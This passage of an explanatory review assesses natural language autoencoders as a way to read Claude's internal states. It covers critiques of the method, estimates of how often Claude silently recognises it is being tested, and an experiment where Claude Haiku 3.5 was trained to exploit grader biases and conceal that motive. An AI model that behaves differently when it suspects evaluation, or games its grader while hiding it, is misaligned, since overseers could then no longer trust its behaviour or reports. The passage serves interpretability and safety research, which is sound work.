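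Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured Claude's "latent belief" about the situation. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of the instructions would respond in the same way. The experiment supports an effect reading of "even numbers are rewarded", but that phrase describes the prompt. To test a claim about belief, researchers would have to change only a phrase such as "the model suspects", and Šekrst and Geld suggest using the same procedure to do so. If the edit didn't change the reconstruction, the score would not support the phrase. If it did, researchers could steer Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaved as they would expect if the phrase were true.

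*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such descriptions help explain behaviour more generally. The researchers asked an AI agent to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's response. Access to a natural language autoencoder did not improve its predictions, nor did access to sparse-autoencoder labels or an activation oracle. For edits that did change the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly gave the cause in only 0.6% of cases. Three of the four researchers had also worked on Anthropic's original paper.

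### Suspecting a test or recognising an exam

Anthropic uses the descriptions to estimate how often Claude recognises a test without mentioning it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens of Claude's response in each transcript. They counted a transcript as "aware" if a language model found a reference to an evaluation in at least one description. Anthropic reports rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of coding problems, 16% on a test of destructive coding, and under 1% on ordinary conversations.

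The printed examples of awareness include "this is a safety evaluation context", but also "Consistent with swebench task format" and "Hausa/Yoruba MMLU-style question conventions" (MMLU is a widely used exam for language models). The last two describe a kind of text. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. At least in those cases, the measure responded to the topic, not to a suspicion that Claude was being tested.

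The measure passed three further checks. It was usually higher on evaluations than in ordinary use, it rose and fell when the researchers steered Claude towards or away from awareness of testing, and it tended to fall when they made prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would pass these checks too. For instance, one rewrite turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone working in a lab, which removed both the exam format and the reason to suspect a test.

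Researchers could separate the two by comparing two messages. In one, a student pastes in an old exam question and asks for help. In the other, a tester writes a casual, realistic request but mentions that it is a test. The student's message should score higher than the tester's on a measure of exam format and lower on a measure of suspicion. The low rate in ordinary conversations is some evidence against the exam explanation, since students ask chatbots about exam questions, but Anthropic does not report the rate for those conversations separately.

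The absence of such a phrase is weak evidence that Claude suspects nothing. In the blackmail test, Claude sometimes wrote that it might be in a test, but this suspicion did not appear in the descriptions at neighbouring tokens.

An experiment with a planted motive is better evidence that the method can uncover something hidden. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. An AI investigator with a natural language autoencoder identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% without the autoencoder. But the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so it may have recognised one of the model's odd habits and added an explanation from its own knowledge. That explanation could still help an investigator, but it would not show that the activation contained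 the motive.

### Turning the explanations into feature labels

A small LessWrong experiment in 2026 used these descriptions to label features of Gemma 3 27B, including the "Redbubble" feature discussed earlier. For each of 40 features, the experimenter took the five texts that activated it most and generated a description of the model's activation at the token in each text where the feature was strongest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then summarised the five descriptions as a single label. For comparison, it also wrote labels directly from the texts.

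Both kinds of label scored close to chance in this preliminary test. The standard method's poor result suggests a problem with the test itself. The labels came from the five strongest texts but were scored on the next ten, which often had little in common with them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether natural language autoencoders would produce better or worse labels under fairer conditions.

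The labels did differ in wording. Those based on the descriptions often concerned sentence structure, such as "truncated phrases requiring completion", while those based on the texts tended to name particular tokens, such as currency symbols. Anthropic had originally prompted Claude to describe what must come next in a text, which may have influenced the labels through the verbalizer. If so, prompting Claude to describe feelings could produce more emotional labels, although the Carthage experiments suggest that training would remove mentions of feelings that didn't help reconstruction.
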